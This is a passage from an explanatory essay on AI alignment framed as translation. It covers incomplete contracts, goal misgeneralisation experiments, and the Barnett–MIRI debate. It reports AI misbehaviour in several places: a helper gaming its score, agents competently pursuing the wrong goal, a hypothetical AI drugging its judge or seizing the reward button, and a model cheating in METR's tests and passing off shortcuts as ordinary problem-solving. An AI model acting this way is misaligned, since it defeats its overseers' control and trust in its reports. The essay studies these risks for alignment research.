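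The usual method is to have people rate the model's answers, but an English speaker can't tell which of two translations from Klingon is better. Another method, *debate*, has two models argue in front of a human judge. If one translates "qapla" as "great success" and the other as "minor success", they have to cite hundreds of sentences containing the word. Each sentence is weak evidence, and its interpretation depends on other words the judge doesn't know either.

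A commenter suggested having the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed this Klingon phrase and concluded that it means". Christiano answered that a smart model would predict what human researchers would conclude, which might be less than the model itself could work out. He had what he called a vague hope of training a helper to explain Klingon to a person, and scoring the helper by how well the person then predicts the next Klingon word. Good explanations should improve the predictions, but the helper could also just tell the person the next word, and he had no reliable way to rule that out.

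Wentworth asks how people can convey to a machine what they want, while Christiano asks how a machine can convey to people what it has learned. The second problem arises whenever a model learns something from data that no person has learned. If a model predicts that a business plan will make money, the user can trust the prediction without understanding the reasons for it, or ignore it and perhaps lose to a competitor who trusts it. The user has no equivalent of the bilingual graders in the hospital studies, who could catch the "changes in poetry".

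*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* calls these problems mesatranslation, which deals with machines whose concepts are cruder than ours, and metatranslation, which deals with machines whose concepts go beyond ours. The essay predicts that ordinary progress in AI will solve most of mesatranslation. To show how hard metatranslation might be, it notes that rats have a brain region that helps them recognise objects, and challenges anyone who thinks metatranslation is easy to translate a rat's view of the world into a human one.

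### Contracts that leave things out

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. In a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side has written that the seller is excused if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI reward functions to such contracts. Contracts have gaps because people overlook things, because drafting is expensive, and because courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts nobody can verify. In AI, the counterpart of an unenforceable term is a goal that no known training method can teach.

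Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. The parties may expect to learn more and renegotiate, or prefer to let a judge fill the gaps later. So Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat misspecified rewards as routine and "largely unavoidable", and ask how to design rewards that work well despite their gaps. One lesson from economics is that rewarding whatever is easy to measure can do harm. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, the manager who could measure only her team's speed might do better not to reward it.

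The proposal's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path, and because its reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose written contract also leaves out vases walks round it. She knows her agreement includes *implied terms* from law and custom, and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

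A rule about vases would not give the robot this ability. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and there isn't time to go around the vase, most people would accept breaking it. They might not if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that AI systems learn to predict whether a community would condemn an action in a given situation, and count that condemnation against the action.

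This differs from Wentworth's approach, because people who sign contracts expect the writing to lose some of their intent and rely on institutions to repair the loss. The Waitangi Tribunal does this for a text from 1840. Current language models were trained on a lot of text about what people condemn, so they may be able to make many of the predictions that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted. But the mover also avoids the vase because she would suffer for breaking it. A robot can predict the same disapproval and still break the vase, unless its designers have made the prediction affect its actions.

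### Whether alignment needs language

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, makes the stronger claim that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He starts from the *principal-agent problem*, which can arise when one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act on its behalf. An earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), gives the example of a customer who orders groceries online. She wants fresh food, while the grocer wants to get rid of items close to their expiry date, and she can't watch him choose.

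LaCroix argues that the root problem is that the two sides know different things. In a standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what she wants, even if his interests conflict with hers. An agent can also fail a principal whose interests he shares. If she picks a number and both win a prize if he guesses it, he will usually guess wrong unless she can tell him the number. LaCroix concludes that alignment requires a way to transfer information. Complex values require a system as flexible as language, which can combine a limited vocabulary into unlimited new sentences.

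He also argues that watching people's behaviour is no substitute, partly because their values change and asking someone what she prefers is much faster than waiting to see what she does.

The contract argument assumes that the principal can enforce the contract, and LaCroix acknowledges that the model is an idealisation. A customer who sees the grocer pack old lettuce can refuse to pay. If the grocer already has her money and there is no court, seeing the lettuce doesn't help her. Many worries about advanced AI concern agents that their principals could no longer control, and more information alone would not fix that.

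LaCroix doesn't think language models are grounds for optimism, because he thinks they are good at the form of language but lack understanding. But he also says his argument requires only a *functional* grasp of language, and coding agents gave evidence of that when they completed most of Liu and colleagues' tasks from complete written instructions. His main claim, that robust alignment requires language, is harder to test. He would count it as support if models with better language turned out to be better aligned, but the lack of such a link wouldn't refute him, because he claims only that language is necessary, not that it is enough. To refute him, someone would have to achieve robust alignment without language.

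### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Alignment involves more than translation, because an AI trained on a perfectly accurate statement of what people want may still learn to pursue something else. In one example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, gaining reward for a correct sphere and losing it for a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

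The reward was correct throughout, but "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other bot" had led to the same behaviour in training. Shah and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. When they flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. They count this as a loss of ability, and it did less harm than competently following the wrong bot.

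Language models can do this too. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, by first asking the user for each unknown value. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, the model often asked, "What's 6?" It behaved as if the goal was to ask at least one question before answering, although the instruction in its prompt was to answer once it knew all the values.

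These results support what Wentworth says about examples, since the agent generalised from its training in the wrong way. They also show that checking the reward for errors isn't enough, because the reward had none. More varied training can help. In another experiment, agents collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents that trained for only 25 steps at a time almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents that trained for 100 steps at a time also met situations without monsters and learned to switch to apples. The 25-step agents had never received a reward for a shield, so their training did contain evidence of the right goal, but it didn't penalise the wrong one enough.

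*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can make both kinds of mistake at once, since an imperfect reward can teach a goal that also generalises badly. Making the system more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that chooses actions by predicting their effects and applying a learned idea of what is good. If that idea is wrong, better predictions make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

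### When there is nothing settled to translate

A translator works from an original text, but people who instruct an AI don't always have a settled intent for it to work from. Suppose a council asks an AI to make the town centre "livelier". Shopkeepers want more foot traffic and longer opening hours, while the people who live above the shops want to sleep. The AI could know exactly what every resident means by "lively" and still have no single intent to carry out, because the council never settled the disagreement.

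One person's wishes can be unsettled too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called human preferences "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a person's preferences result partly from her predictions of how other people will react. If so, an AI can't learn what she prefers without considering the community around her.

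An AI can still help in these cases by showing the council how each plan would affect noise and trade, then working with the council to revise the plans. This is more like an architect working with a client than a translator working from a text. Wentworth's proposal could include this if the first request the machine had to understand were "help us work out what we want". But the machine would then influence the answer as well as convey it, and nobody could check the result against an earlier intent.

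### Understanding a request and acting on it

A system may also translate a request perfectly but not do what the person meant. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* quotes an example from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI whose final goal is to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may know that nobody meant this, but it pursues happiness as its code defines it, and takes account of what the programmers meant only if that helps it reach this goal. The British railway workers of 1972 likewise understood what their employer wanted but did not do it.

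Wentworth could answer that the translation isn't finished until the message reaches whatever determines the machine's behaviour. This saves the proposal by giving "translation" a broader meaning than usual. A translator who gets a union's members to understand a request from management has done her job, even if they refuse it.

### What language models' good behaviour proves

GPT-4 prompted a dispute over this distinction. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) asks whether the model's grasp of ordinary requests counts against earlier warnings from MIRI. In one essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI imagined a man wishing for his mother to get further from the centre of a burning building. The wish leaves out that he wants her alive and unhurt. Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk with the story of Mickey Mouse, who tells an enchanted broom to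 fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room.

Barnett argues that MIRI described two difficulties: specifying what people value in a form that a machine can use, and getting the machine to care about it. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person and would give its judgements when asked. He thinks this makes the first difficulty look smaller than MIRI had suggested but doesn't change the second.

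Members of MIRI replied that the difficulty had always been getting an AI to care. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect judge of outcomes would not be enough, because someone must physically connect it to the AI. If the judge is a person pressing a reward button, the AI may learn to drug the person or seize the button. Barnett thought people could keep control of the judging, since evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it and other software can help monitor the AI.

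The historical record supports Barnett's narrow claim. The 2017 research agenda he quotes calls it implausible to write out people's intentions in full for a machine, even for simple tasks, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected language abilities like GPT-4's so early. The agenda also says that an AI must be built to pursue the intended goals as well as understand them, which is still MIRI's position. Barnett's suggestion that a model's judgement could adequately measure human values is more doubtful. A model that judges ordinary outcomes correctly may misjudge strange ones, and a strong optimiser would search for outcomes that the model wrongly approves.

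In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, the host asked Soares why helpful systems like ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope, and he answered with an analogy to human evolution. MIRI's 2017 agenda contains a version of this analogy, in which natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but people who learn this don't give up contraceptives. An online supplement to the book, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that an AI's good behaviour now is weak evidence of what it will prefer when it is smarter and has far more options.

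*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply by someone about to join Anthropic, questions the premise that AI motives will be alien. Developers first train models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models may acquire many human concepts and perhaps some human motives. Early humans had no comparable source of information about what evolution was selecting for. Even so, human writing describes cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and a model can learn to predict a motive without having it.

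The results from 2026 partly support both sides. Coding agents struggle with incomplete instructions, which shows that they understand less of what people want than a conversation with them might suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests may be a case of a model understanding what its users want and doing something else, but the models in Thaman's study often described their shortcuts as ordinary problem-solving, so some of them may have thought the shortcuts were allowed. Researchers could begin to tell the two explanations apart by describing the same shortcut to the model in a new conversation and asking whether the user would approve. If the model answers no but still takes the shortcut when given the task, explaining more clearly what the user wants is unlikely to help.
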